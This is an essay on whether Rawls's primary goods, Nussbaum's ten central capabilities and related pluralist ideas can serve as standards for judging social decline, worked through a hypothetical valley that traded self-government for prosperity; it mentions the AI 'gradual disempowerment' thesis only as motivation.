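# Capability lists, primary goods and overlapping consensus as baselines for judging social decline

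## What a claim of social decline needs

Social decline is the worsening of a society as a whole over time. People claim to see it in morals, schools, religion, politics and work, and a common reply is that they merely miss the world of their youth. Answering this requires a standard that isn't just one side's taste. Since the 1970s philosophers have drawn up short lists of goods that people with very different aims might all accept, mostly to work out what a just state owes its citizens or what makes a life go well. Such a list might also be used to judge whether a society has declined. This matters for current arguments about artificial intelligence, where some writers warn that replacing people with AI step by step could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, a thesis called *gradual disempowerment*.

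### A valley at two dates

In a hypothetical valley of small towns, the residents at the earlier date are poor and many die young, but they run most of their own affairs. They elect the school board, sit on the committee that allocates the river's water, debate the road tax at public meetings, and sometimes vote out a mayor. At the later date, their descendants live longer, have better houses and more money. A regional authority runs the schools, water and roads, and runs them well. Residents can send it comments, but no one can remember a comment changing a decision. In surveys they say they are satisfied with their lives, and few mention the old meetings.

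The earlier residents would probably call this a decline. But suppose they also believed that servants should not be allowed in the hall. A standard that included everything they valued would count the admission of servants as a loss, alongside the loss of the school board. If the earlier people's values alone decide, nearly every change of values counts as a decline, and we learn little from the judgment beyond the fact that values changed.

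The later residents are content, but their contentment formed under the arrangements being judged. Amartya Sen, the economist who founded the capability approach, raised this objection to theories that equate wellbeing with satisfaction. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns reports in an essay on his work that he refused to accept that a contented slave or an oppressed housewife is leading a good life. If reported satisfaction settled the matter, no society could decline as long as its people got used to the result. Yet the later residents may have good reason to be content. The meetings may have been long and dull, and two or three families may have dominated them. To tell whether people have got used to a loss or sensibly given up a chore, an observer already needs a standard that comes from neither date.

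Counting only what both generations value does not help either. Longer lives and better houses would count, but the say over the schools would not, because the later residents do not miss it. The comparison would then show an improvement while leaving out the one item in dispute.

The valley is invented, but its combination of gains and losses is plausible. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017), Robeyns describes an OECD initiative that reconstructed ten dimensions of wellbeing between 1820 and 2000. Education and health correlated strongly with income per head, but the quality of political institutions, homicide rates and exposure to conflict did not. We therefore cannot infer the quality of a country's political institutions from its income, though the finding does not show that any country traded its citizens' influence for wealth.

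### Yardstick and reference level

A *baseline* has two parts. The *yardstick* is what an observer measures, such as income, health, influence over institutions, or several of these together. The *reference level* is the level the observer compares against, either one that counts as enough or an earlier one.

Changing the measure can reverse a ranking. In the early 1980s, by Sen's figures, Brazil and Mexico had more than seven times the income per head of India, China and Sri Lanka, yet Sri Lanka had the best record of the five on life expectancy, infant mortality and child deaths. Jean Drèze and Sen later compared India with the fifteen other poorest countries outside sub-Saharan Africa. India came first in income per head, ninth in life expectancy and thirteenth in access to improved sanitation. Robeyns cites both comparisons and a smaller case that is closer to the valley. Jonathan Wolff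 and Avner De-Shalit looked at a policy of clearing a slum by moving its inhabitants into new tower blocks. The new flats were more hygienic, so measuring hygiene alone would have shown only progress, but the move also broke up networks of neighbours that might not re-form.

The choice of reference level is a separate problem. The reference may be an earlier state of the same society, or it may be a *threshold*, a level of some good below which a person lacks what society owes them. The same measurements can give opposite answers depending on which is used. Suppose the later residents still have a little influence over the regional authority, and a little is enough for decency. They have lost some influence since the earlier date, but none of them falls below the threshold. The servants of the earlier valley, who had no influence, fell below it even in the supposed golden age. When one person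 complains that "we have less say than our grandparents" and another answers that "we have plenty", both may be right, and more data on participation will not settle the disagreement because they are using different reference levels.

Critics also need to defend the earlier date they choose, because comparing today with the year after a great reform will lead to a gloomier conclusion than comparing it with a year of famine.

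### Many values, and many views about them

The valley gained health and lost self-government. Isaiah Berlin, the political philosopher and historian of ideas, made famous *value pluralism*, the view that there are several real values and no single scale that ranks them all, so there is none for weighing health against self-government. He defined pluralism against monism. According to the entry on Berlin in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a monist assumes that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that a dependable path leads to these answers, and that the answers fit together without conflict. Berlin attacked the last assumption hardest. He thought liberty can clash with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even when nobody has misunderstood either value. He also thought values could be incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure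 and that no rule gives one of them priority in every case. But he held that the first duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, which in the valley favours the later date, when fewer people die young.

Critics have long complained that this is relativism. Baghramian and Carter (2025), in *Relativism*, roughly define relativism as the view that right and wrong, among other things, are products of differing conventions and frameworks and have authority only within the context that gave rise to them. A relativist could say that the valley had its own standards at each date and that there is nothing more to discuss. Berlin compared relativism to a conversation between a person who likes white coffee and a person who likes it black, in which neither can give the other a reason. He thought moral disagreement was different, because people can understand values they do not share, and because humanity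 limits what can be a value at all. In a passage that appears in Shunya's blog post *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he guesses that the number of values a person can pursue while remaining recognisably human is perhaps 74, 122 or 26, but in any case finite. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, similarly says that pluralists, unlike relativists, accept rational constraints on what can count as a moral value.

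Berlin admitted that only a small minority of people had ever upheld liberty as an ideal, but he still held it to be a genuine value for everyone. On that view, the indifference of the valley's later residents to the old hall does not prove that the hall was worthless.

Berlin called values objective without settling why, which is a problem for claims of decline that rely on his view. On one reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers, a value is objective because it is a fact about the people who hold it. If so, self-government stopped being a value in the valley when the residents stopped caring about it, and the later generation has lost nothing of value. On the other reading, certain facts about human nature make some things good for people, and a whole generation can fail to see that something is good. Only the second reading gives much support to the claim that contented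 people have lost something. Incommensurability raises a similar problem. If it means only that no formula ranks values, people can still compare particular cases with care. If it means that no comparison is possible, then preferring the valley at one date over the other is arbitrary, and it becomes hard to see how pluralism differs from relativism in practice.

Value pluralism is a view about values, whereas the American political philosopher John Rawls used *reasonable pluralism* to name the fact that citizens of a free society hold many different *comprehensive doctrines*, which are religions, philosophies or worldviews that cover most of what matters in life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes this variety as effectively permanent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, it arises when human reason works normally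 under reasonably favourable conditions, not from stupidity or selfishness, although Rawls's explanation of how this happens remains controversial. Rawls inferred, as *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* sets out, that uniting a society on one such doctrine would take an oppressive use of state power.

A devout resident who believes that every good comes from God is a monist about value, but she may still be one of Rawls's reasonable citizens. She could not accept a baseline that required her to believe in value pluralism, even if Kyle Johannsen is right, in *Species of Pluralism in Political Philosophy* (2021), that pluralism is part of the best explanation of why reasonable people disagree. A list with several entries does not require this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that almost everyone accepts that many different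 things bear value, including philosophers who trace all value back to one source. She can accept health and political influence as two entries on a list and keep her own account of why both matter.

### Thin accounts, functionings and capabilities

This is the thought behind a *thin account of the good*, a short list of goods meant to be acceptable to people whose full ideas of a good life differ. A thick account fills in the picture. The earlier residents had one: a good life was that of a neighbour who turns up, speaks in the hall and takes a turn on the water committee. A thin account might keep only the opportunity to influence the decisions that govern one's life, and leave it open whether a good person uses it. (Rawls himself contrasted "thin" with "full". His thin theory explains the value of certain goods before anyone has settled on principles of justice, and the full theory draws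 on those principles.)

The capability approach, which Sen introduced in a 1979 lecture, provides terms for separating an opportunity from its use. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as voting or being nourished. A *capability* is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not they use it. In Robeyns's example of travel, two people may both stay at home, one because she likes it there and the other because she has no way to leave. Only the first has the capability to travel. In the later valley, nobody sits on the water committee. If seats are open and the residents would rather fish, they have given up a functioning but kept the capability. If the authority has abolished the committee, they have lost both. A satisfaction survey could produce identical results in the two cases.

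Other people's choices can also destroy a capability, as the economist Kaushik Basu pointed out in 1987. Robeyns gives the example of a family that can pay for only one child's higher education, so the youngest has the opportunity only if no older sibling has taken it. Town meetings are vulnerable in a different way, because a resident can take part only if enough neighbours come. If too many neighbours each freely decide to stay at home, a resident who still wants to take part may have no meeting to attend.

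The words "functioning" and "capability" are morally neutral. Robeyns counts being depressed and belonging to a criminal network as functionings, and she cites Nussbaum's argument that nobody has reason to protect the capability to rape. Some cases are ambiguous. Caring for a relative may be a joy, or a burden that falls on a woman because nobody else will take it up. So a person who decides to measure capabilities must still decide which ones count as good and why.

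Three candidate baselines offer answers to that question or a closely related one. Rawls's *primary goods* are things citizens need whatever their aims: liberties, opportunities, powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who did most to develop the capability approach after Sen, lists ten *central capabilities* and holds that a decent political order secures each of them for every person up to a threshold. According to *objective-list theories* of wellbeing, certain things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

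### Five requirements

A baseline fit to settle the case of the valley would have to meet five requirements.

People with rival values must be able to accept the baseline. In *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, Larmore (2009) presents the liberal argument that political principles are coercive, so they should be justifiable to everyone they bind and rest as far as possible on a minimal morality that reasonable people can share. Saying that the valley has declined coerces nobody, but acting on that claim can, for instance by abolishing the regional authority and obliging residents to serve on committees again. A resident who wants to be left alone with her orchard may then ask why she should give that up for someone else's ideal. The baseline is acceptable if she could endorse it from within her own outlook, even if she does not endorse it now or would dislike some of the judgments it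 supports.

Agreement among the living is not enough, because the baseline must also be independent of the taste of one time and place. Everyone in the earlier valley, servants included, might have agreed that servants did not belong in the hall. One remedy is to describe goods without their local form. Robeyns distinguishes owning a house, which depends on particular social institutions, from being safely sheltered, which matters anywhere. Similarly, "a seat in the town hall" becomes "an effective say over one's institutions". But an admirer of the old valley may object that the good was sitting in that hall with those neighbours, and that the general phrase leaves this out.

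A baseline for judging social decline must be definite enough to rule something out, since people in any century could accept a vague enough list. Berlin's shared human core is too vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens it to the human face, which varies enormously but which people can still tell from a non-human one without a formula. That may be enough to condemn human sacrifice, but it is little help in judging a water authority. The economist John Roemer has likewise criticised the capability approach in general as too loosely specified. A fair test of a baseline is whether its supporters can describe in advance one change that would count as decline and another that would not, however many people disliked it.

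Besides having an independent origin, the baseline must stay stable as values change. A good may drop off the list because people have stopped missing it. Or the word may stay while its meaning shifts, so that "participation" comes to include sending comments that nobody acts on. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, expects something similar to happen to "consent" as AI systems win their users' trust. The list can still be revised, and the residents learned something when they let the servants in, but a good must not be dropped merely because the society has stopped providing it.

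Finally, the baseline must be able to rank two dates. Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, separate two ideas. Values are incommensurable when they cannot be reduced to a common measure, and options are incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other. So even if liberty and health are incommensurable, the valley could still be better at one date than at the other. The ranking is easiest under *dominance*, where one situation is better than another on at least one listed good and worse on none. Neither date dominates in the valley, since health rose and influence fell. The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that even dominance settles the ranking. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a life with extra pleasure and everything else unchanged may be no better overall, because the pleasure now unbalances it. If she is right, a baseline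 needs some account of how its goods fit together before it can rank any two dates.

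## Rawls's primary goods

Rawls drew up his list to compare people living under different institutions, and it needs some adaptation to compare a society with its own past. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own class, talents or aims. He calls this situation the *original position*. The primary goods give these people a reason to prefer one set of institutions to another, even though they do not know what they will want in life. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the *difference principle*, under which inequalities of income and wealth must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

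Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, gives the list in its mature form:

- basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience
- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a range of real opportunities to choose from
- the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of authority
- income and wealth, as means that serve almost any purpose
- the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of institutions that people normally need in order to be sure of their own worth and pursue their aims with confidence

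All five are social goods, which institutions distribute. Rawls put health, vigour and intelligence among the natural primary goods, which institutions affect but do not distribute. The longer lives of the valley's later residents therefore enter the comparison only indirectly, through income and medical care. The entry on offices covers more than political positions. *Primary goods, social* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) quotes a version in which Rawls gives particular weight to positions in "the main political and economic institutions", so it matters who runs the valley's largest employer as well as who sits on the valley's boards.

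### From what people want to what citizens need

In 1971 Rawls derived the list from an account of a person's good as the success of the most rational long-term plan of life open to him, one that schedules his activities so that his desires do not interfere with each other. Plans differ enormously, but more liberty, opportunity and income generally help people succeed in whatever they have planned, so a rational person will want more of these things whatever else he wants. People with different plans can therefore compare their positions by how much of these goods they have. They could not agree on how to measure happiness or on whose plan is worth more, so Rawls refuses to consider how much satisfaction people get from the goods.

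The phrase "whatever else he wants" can express a generalisation about human psychology or rest on an ideal of what a person is. On the first reading, a hermit who has no use for wealth is a counterexample, and a generation that loses interest in holding office would remove offices from the list. In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls admits that the original text left this open, and he chooses the second reading. On the revised view, people have two *moral powers*: a capacity for a sense of justice, and a capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worthwhile in human life. Primary goods are what people need, over a complete life, as free and equal citizens who exercise these powers and cooperate with one another.

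Rawls derives the primary goods from the two moral powers. Citizens need the political liberties and freedom of speech and assembly to develop their sense of justice and to judge public policies rationally. They need liberty of conscience, freedom of association and free choice of occupation to work out what they think is worthwhile and to change their minds about it. Income and wealth help them exercise both powers and pursue almost any other aim. Rawls stresses that citizens need these things whether or not they want them.

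Rawls made the change because of pluralism as well as ambiguity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recast the role of political philosophy in *Political Liberalism* (1993) to accommodate the lasting variety of comprehensive doctrines. A list that depended on a general theory of the human good would itself belong to one disputed doctrine. By deriving the goods from an idea of citizenship alone, he hoped to leave room for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principles for reasons drawn from their own doctrines.

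His claim to neutrality became narrower as a result. Rawls rejects the idea of achieving neutrality by surveying the doctrines people actually hold and averaging what their followers need, because he does not aim to strike a balance between doctrines. He writes that the goods are "fair to free and equal citizens". On the 1971 account, one could tell the resident of the early valley who thought that servants did not belong in the hall that she, like everyone else, would want liberty and opportunity under any plan of life. On the later account, one must first persuade her to regard the servants as her equals, and if she refuses, she has no reason to accept the list.

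The revision is still an improvement for judging decline. On the psychological reading, the later residents' indifference to the water committee would have been evidence that seats on it are not a primary good. The revised account bases primary goods on what people need as citizens, which their indifference does not show, so an observer can count the loss of those seats even if no one misses them.

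### The charge of individualism

Two early critics argued that the list favours some ways of life over others, even among people who accept equal citizenship. Adrian Piper summarises both in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), objected to the assumption that people in the original position prefer more primary goods to fewer. She argued that this assumption would produce a society based on a preference for more wealth over less, which someone who turned out to be a socialist could not accept. Thomas Nagel, in a review of Rawls's book the same year, argued that the concept of primary goods biases the choice of principles towards individualism and against conceptions of the good that depend on relations among people. People who hold such conceptions may find, once the veil of ignorance lifts, that they have committed themselves to arrangements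 that violate their deepest convictions.

Piper points out that these critics all assume the people behind the veil are mature persons who will live in the society they choose, remember choosing it, and possibly regret it. A defender of Rawls could drop that assumption and treat the original position purely as a way of reasoning, so that nobody later feels betrayed. But the complaint doesn't depend on the thought experiment, because real socialists and monks have to live under institutions that use the list of primary goods, and they can ask why a measure built around individual shares should apply to them.

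Part of Rawls's reply is that wealth need not be private. He argued in a 1975 essay, *Fairness to Goodness*, and again in *Justice as Fairness*, that a congregation has a say over what its church owns, academics have a say over their university's funds, and citizens benefit from public goods such as clean air. All of these can go into the index. He also denies that his principles require a society to grow richer without end, and allows for John Stuart Mill's idea of a just society in which capital accumulation has stopped. The principles also do not include a natural right to private property in the means of production. In his view, whether a property-owning democracy or a liberal form of socialism would realise them better depends on each country's history and traditions.

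These replies answer Schwartz's socialist fairly well, since she can live in a socialist country, own things in common and decline to get richer. They answer Nagel less well. A monastery can hold its land in common because everyone who dislikes the life can live somewhere else, but the good life in the early valley depended on neighbours continuing to take part. No individual share of liberty or income secures that, and when the neighbours freely stop, those who want to continue have not suffered an injustice. Rawls can fairly say that a way of life that needs reluctant participants has no claim on them, which is a good answer to a complaint of injustice. But a person who says that the valley has declined may not be alleging an injustice, and an observer who uses the list of primary goods would record no loss.

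### Equal goods, unequal lives

Sen (1979) raised a different objection to the list in *Equality of What?*, the lecture that introduced the capability approach. Even when people agree that the goods matter, equal amounts of them can leave two people with very different lives.

In an example with invented figures, two residents of the valley, Marta and Owen, have the same rights, the same access to office and the same income of 2,000 a month. Marta walks almost everywhere and spends 100 a month on transport, which leaves her 1,900. Owen uses a wheelchair and spends 600 on an adapted van and a paid helper to reach the same places, which leaves him 1,400. If he spent only 100, he would also keep 1,900, but he would rarely leave the house. He would need an income of 2,500 to match both her mobility and the money she has left. Measured in primary goods, however, the two are equally well off. A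 neighbour who walks earns 1,900 and also spends 100 on transport. In a just society, as Rawls describes it, the least advantaged are the people in the lowest income class, so the difference principle gives her prospects priority over Owen's, although she has 1,800 left after transport and he has 1,400.

Sen imagines a disabled person who has no shortage of primary goods. He is also no less happy than anyone else, because he has a cheerful disposition, low aspirations, or a religious belief that he will be rewarded after death. If we still think such a person has a claim to help, the claim cannot come from low satisfaction or a shortage of primary goods. Sen thought it came from a lack of *basic capabilities*, such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, or take part in the life of the community. He accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism for locating advantage in the goods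 themselves rather than in the relationship between goods and persons.

Rawls had set such cases aside in 1975, when he revised *A Theory of Justice*. He assumed that everyone's physical needs and psychological capacities fall within a normal range, and he warned that hard cases can distract our moral perception by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that leaving disabilities out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argued that the difficulty extends beyond hard cases, since people's needs vary with health, climate, place, working conditions and body size.

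Rawls later answered more fully that the list does take account of capabilities, because he derived it by asking what people with the two moral powers need. In his view, differences in ability above the minimum that a person needs to be a cooperating member of society do not call for different shares. Fair institutions give everyone the means to train their abilities, and measuring everyone's full range of abilities would be impossible in practice. Illness and accident can push people below the minimum for a time. Rawls deals with these cases by using an index that measures what people can expect over a whole life. Two people can both expect medical care at a certain level, even if one later receives far more of it because she falls ill. Legislators, who know how common and how costly various illnesses are, would set the level and balance it against education, investment, pensions and defence.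 Rawls leaves aside the most severe and permanent disabilities. He writes that he does not know how far his theory extends to them, and that if Sen can work out a plausible view, it might be joined to his own.

This works for Owen if he has broken a leg. It is less clear how it helps him if he will always use a wheelchair and can hold a job, since he is then neither temporarily below the minimum nor outside social cooperation. Rawls could count the van and the helper among the public services in Owen's index, as his remarks on publicly provided goods allow. But he would be adding them because Owen cannot get about without them, so legislators filling in the details of the index would have to look at what people can do with their goods, as Sen asked.

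Sen's argument compares two people at one date, but it also applies to one person at two dates. Suppose the clinic and the bank in a valley close, and the nearest ones are now forty miles away. An elderly resident has the same pension and legal rights as before, but she can do less with them. An economist could account for part of this loss by treating the cost of the journey as a fall in her real income, but if she is too frail to travel, no such correction would capture what she has lost. A society could therefore keep every share of primary goods constant while its members became able to do less.

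### What the list registers and what it misses

The list works well for losses that institutions inflict openly. If the regional authority abolishes the elected school board, residents lose positions that were open to them. They also lose something if the board survives but its decisions no longer bind anyone, because Rawls counts the powers of an office as well as its title. A ban on public meetings would be a loss of liberty, but a fall in church attendance would not, even if believers regret it, as long as people remain free to worship. Supporters of the list can therefore state in advance which changes would count as decline, as definiteness requires. Rawls also rules out some exchanges by giving the basic liberties priority over economic gains. Other exchanges, such as offices against income, require weights. *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006) reports the economist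 Kenneth Arrow's objection that combining several goods into one index is in principle as hard as comparing people's wellbeing directly.

Rawls's list of primary goods covers self-respect only in part. In 1971 he treated a sense of one's own worth as a primary good. He later said that he had failed to separate this attitude from the conditions that support it, and he kept only the conditions, such as citizens having equal basic rights and publicly recognising one another as having them. An observer can check those conditions without knowing how anyone feels, but damage to self-respect then counts only when it comes through institutions. If the valley reintroduced a separate entrance for servants, that would count as a loss. If the later residents felt useless because others now made all the decisions competently on their behalf, the feeling would not count, but the closed offices that caused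 it would.

Rawls's index of primary goods would mostly miss a decline in people's skills. He describes native talents as mere potential, and holds that encouragement, training and institutions decide which small selection of them a person develops. A society can therefore cultivate an ability in one generation and neglect it in the next. But he leaves abilities out of the index as long as people have enough of them to be normal cooperating members of society. If the later residents could no longer chair a meeting, read a budget or argue a case in public, but kept the right to do these things and a fair chance of learning how, their shares of primary goods would be unchanged. The loss would matter to the theory only if people could no longer judge public policies or reconsider their own aims, since primary goods are meant to serve those powers. Rawls provides no measure that would show a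 society approaching that point.

Rawls's list includes the freedom to associate with others, but not friendship, trust or having neighbours who would notice if one fell ill. In Wolff and De-Shalit's example, the families who left the slum for the tower blocks could have kept every liberty and gained income while their old networks broke up. A Rawlsian can reply that the state should not score its citizens' friendships, and many people would agree. That reply justifies leaving friendship out of a theory of what citizens may demand from one another, but a society with fewer friendships could still be worse off.

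The list has a mixed record on independence. It rules out the exclusion of the servants as firmly as the abolition of the school board, so it does more than repeat the preferences of the earlier valley. But it comes from a particular tradition. Rawls specifies the goods by looking to the normal circumstances of life in a democratic society, and he hopes his theory expresses part of the "common core of the democratic tradition". When both dates fall within that tradition, as they do in the valley, the standard is one that the society already professes. An observer who used it to compare a feudal village with the town that replaced it would be applying the later society's ideal to the earlier one. Sen's alternative shares some of this problem, since he concedes that the weights on basic capabilities also depend on culture.

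Whether people accept a judgment of decline depends on how much the observer claims. A devout resident, a socialist and an orchard keeper who wants to be left alone can all agree that citizens need liberties, income and access to office, without agreeing on what a good life is. They can agree because Rawls does not regard people's shares of primary goods as even an approximation to their good as any religion or philosophy defines it. The finding that primary goods have shrunk in the valley therefore supports the claim that its people are worse placed as free and equal citizens. An observer who wants to claim that their lives have got worse needs a list that covers more of life, and will have to win agreement to the extra entries.

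## Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Nussbaum's list includes health, friendship and play as well as liberty and property, so it covers much that Rawls's index leaves out. She draws it up to say what governments owe their citizens. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) also recommends it for comparing the quality of life in different places. But in *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) declines to assess the quality of life in a society as a whole, even for comparison, because she thinks that would require a complete account of value, which politics should not endorse. An observer who uses her list to judge decline therefore has the strongest case when claiming that people have lost something their society owes them.

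### The ten items

The 2011 version of the list contains these items:

1. Life: being able to live a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: being able to enjoy good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move about freely, safe from assault and domestic violence, with opportunities for sexual satisfaction and a choice about having children.
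4. Senses, imagination and thought: being able to use the mind in a way that an adequate education has cultivated, to enjoy and produce works of one's own choosing, and to speak and worship freely.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve, and feel gratitude and justified anger, without fear and anxiety stunting one's emotional development.
6. Practical reason: being able to form a view of what is good and to reflect critically on the plan of one's life.
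7. Affiliation: being able to live with other people, care about them and imagine their situation, and having the social bases of self-respect, which include protection from discrimination.
8. Other species: being able to live in relation to animals, plants and nature, and with concern for them.
9. Play: being able to laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment. The political half is being able to take an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life. The material half is being able to hold property and seek work on equal terms with others, to be free from unwarranted searches, and to use practical reason at work in relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

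Some of this overlaps with Rawls. For example, his social bases of self-respect reappear under affiliation. But Nussbaum words the items in terms of what people can do. The word "effective" in the tenth matters for the valley because residents whose comments never change a decision lack the political half of this capability. Nussbaum makes the same point about women who have a legal right to take part in politics but face violence if they leave the house, and so have that right only on paper.

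Under affiliation, Nussbaum asks governments to protect the institutions that nourish social life. This partly answers Nagel's complaint about individualism, since a town meeting might be such an institution. But she also holds that capabilities belong to individuals first and to groups only derivatively. She observes that many poor people in the Indian state of Gujarat take pride in its economic development though they gain little from it, and she does not count their pride as a reason to be satisfied with their situation. A critic of the later valley would likewise have to show what particular residents can no longer do, not just that a proud tradition has ended.

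### Basic, internal and combined capabilities

Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. *Basic capabilities* are the innate faculties that make later training possible. *Internal capabilities* are abilities and traits that a person has developed, such as literacy, self-confidence or skill in public speaking. *Combined capabilities* are internal capabilities together with political, social and economic conditions in which the person can choose to use them. Nussbaum argues that governments owe everyone a threshold level of combined capability.

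People can therefore lack what they are due in more than one way. A government may educate its citizens well enough to criticise it, then punish them when they do. Or it may open politics to everyone but fail to teach the poor to read. Nussbaum thinks some Indian states do the latter. By her definitions, their poorest citizens have neither the internal nor the combined capability, although these states have done something right by keeping politics open.

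This lets an observer count a loss that Rawls's index mostly misses. If the valley's later residents can no longer chair a meeting or read a budget, they have lost an internal capability, and with it the combined capability to participate effectively, even if every seat on the water committee remains open. Nussbaum adds that people usually acquire an internal capability through some kind of functioning and may lose it when they have no opportunity to function. If the authority abolishes the committee and brings it back thirty years later, the opportunity returns at once, but hardly anyone may still know how to do the work.

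Nussbaum infers from Gujarat's high rate of political participation that it has extended political capabilities widely, and she admits that capabilities are hard to measure any other way. High participation is good evidence that people can take part, but low participation, as in the valley, is weaker evidence that they can't. Where participation is low, an observer would also need to look at people's skills and at what happens to those who try to take part.

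Innate talent does not affect how much anyone is due. Everyone should reach the same threshold, and people who need more help to reach it should get more. For someone with a severe cognitive disability, a surrogate may have to exercise some capabilities, for instance by voting on the person's behalf. Owen, the wheelchair user whose primary goods equalled Marta's, has a straightforward claim because the list includes being able to move about.

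Two items, practical reason and affiliation, have a special role because Nussbaum thinks they should shape all the others. If people eat well but have no power to plan their own health and nutrition, she says, others are taking care of them as we take care of infants. Similarly, a policy on employment must consider relationships at work, and a health service must respect privacy. The comparison with infants only partly fits the valley, because its later residents still plan their own meals, marriages and careers but no longer make the decisions they used to make together.

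Levine, who studies civic life at Tufts University, objects in *introducing the Capabilities Approach* to the responsibility that Nussbaum places on the state. He thinks that citizens owe capabilities to one another and may provide them through government, churches or neighbourhoods. He also complains that she does not ask how people are supposed to get good governments. On Nussbaum's account, the valley's authority has failed to deliver one item on the list. Levine could add that residents who leave all public business to the authority have stopped doing their part.

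### No making up one item with another

A nation cannot meet the need for one capability by providing a great deal of another, or by handing out money. In Nussbaum's example, if a constitution protects religious freedom, a citizen whose government violates that freedom has a claim against it, even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. By this rule, longer lives in the valley do not make up for the loss of political influence.

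The rule applies only to shortfalls below the threshold, and Nussbaum leaves open how a society should treat inequalities above it. She makes an exception for political rights, because she thinks respect for equal dignity requires that they be equal. For example, a system that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, however many votes they had.

The rule also allows people to rank two situations. Nussbaum describes parents in Gujarat who feel they must keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. She calls such choices tragic because every option wrongs someone, but she thinks tragic options can sometimes be ranked. In a play by Aeschylus, Eteocles chooses to kill his brother rather than let his city be destroyed. She thinks the killing is a horrible wrong but the alternative is clearly worse. One could likewise say that the later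 valley is better overall but still wrongs its residents. Nussbaum would then ask whether anyone could remove the conflict. The state of Kerala did so by introducing flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the children's lost wages, and India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools.

Wolff and De-Shalit, whose slum-clearance case showed the danger of measuring hygiene alone, propose two additions that Nussbaum accepts. One is *capability security*, which means that people should be able to count on keeping a capability. Nussbaum illustrates it with Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who left an abusive husband and lived on a loan from her brothers. They could call in the loan at any time, so her opportunities became secure only when she replaced it with a loan from SEWA, an Indian organisation that supports working women. Similarly, even if the valley's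 water is as clean as ever, residents' access to it is less secure than before if the authority can now cut off the supply without asking anyone. Security depends on people's actual position, so a government cannot make them secure by persuading them that they are.

The other addition is the *fertile functioning*, which tends to promote further capabilities, as access to credit did for Vasanti. A government with limited funds may start with the fertile ones, but it still owes people the rest.

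### How Nussbaum justifies the list

*Capabilities for All?* (Begon, 2017) traces a change in Nussbaum's method. In the early 1990s Nussbaum asked which things are so important that we would not count a life as human without them, and she looked for the answer in human experience, including myths about gods and beasts. Her later argument has roughly four stages and starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity.

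Nussbaum starts from the intuition that some living conditions give people a life worthy of their dignity and others do not. She admits that the notion of dignity is vague and that people can use it capriciously. It cannot settle on its own what belongs on the list, so she treats it as one part of a theory whose parts clarify one another.

The next stage is to argue for each candidate capability. Being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head is a human ability, but nobody needs it for a dignified life. Other cases take long debate. For centuries people did not recognise that a wife's right to refuse sex was crucial to her bodily integrity. Nussbaum thinks we establish such a right by showing how it bears on entitlements that people already accept, such as a woman's health and her equality as a citizen and worker.

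Principles and judgments then have to fit together, through a process Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. A person compares a principle with their most confident judgments about particular cases and revises either until the whole is stable. For example, if society should aim at satisfaction, a school system could turn away many children with severe cognitive disabilities, because they might be satisfied without any education. Most people who consider the case judge that this wrongs the children, so they must give up either that judgment or the principle. Nussbaum gives up the principle. American courts that opened public schools to such children relied on dignity at crucial points.

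Nussbaum puts the list forward for people in other societies to discuss and amend. She words the items generally so that each nation can specify them in light of its own history, and she also leaves the exact thresholds to nations. She hopes that people of different faiths can accept the list for political purposes. The quality of the arguments matters in this discussion, not the number of supporters, because unjust conditions may have shaped what people want. Nussbaum adds that "capability" has an advantage over "rights", a word many associate with the European Enlightenment, since people in every culture ask what they are able to do. Levine defends having a single list because he thinks people who reject an item should say what is wrong with it. He thinks it makes no sense to say that bodily integrity is a capability "for you, but not for us".

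### Sen's refusal to fix a list

Sen has never supplied a list for his own version of the approach. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, explains that people assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or judging whether a country respects human rights. Each purpose needs its own selection and weights, which people should choose by reasoning together in public. He rejects a single "fixed and final" list for every purpose because it could not respond to what people come to understand.

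Nussbaum had argued a year earlier that Sen's "perspective of freedom" is too vague to support a theory of justice, because some freedoms limit others, some are trivial and some are bad. Without a list, she argued, one can compare health care in two countries but cannot say what level of health care a just society owes its citizens. She accepted that any list should be tentative and open to revision, so the comparison to a mausoleum does not fit her proposal well. In 2011 she also conceded that someone who only wants to compare countries need not fix the items in advance.

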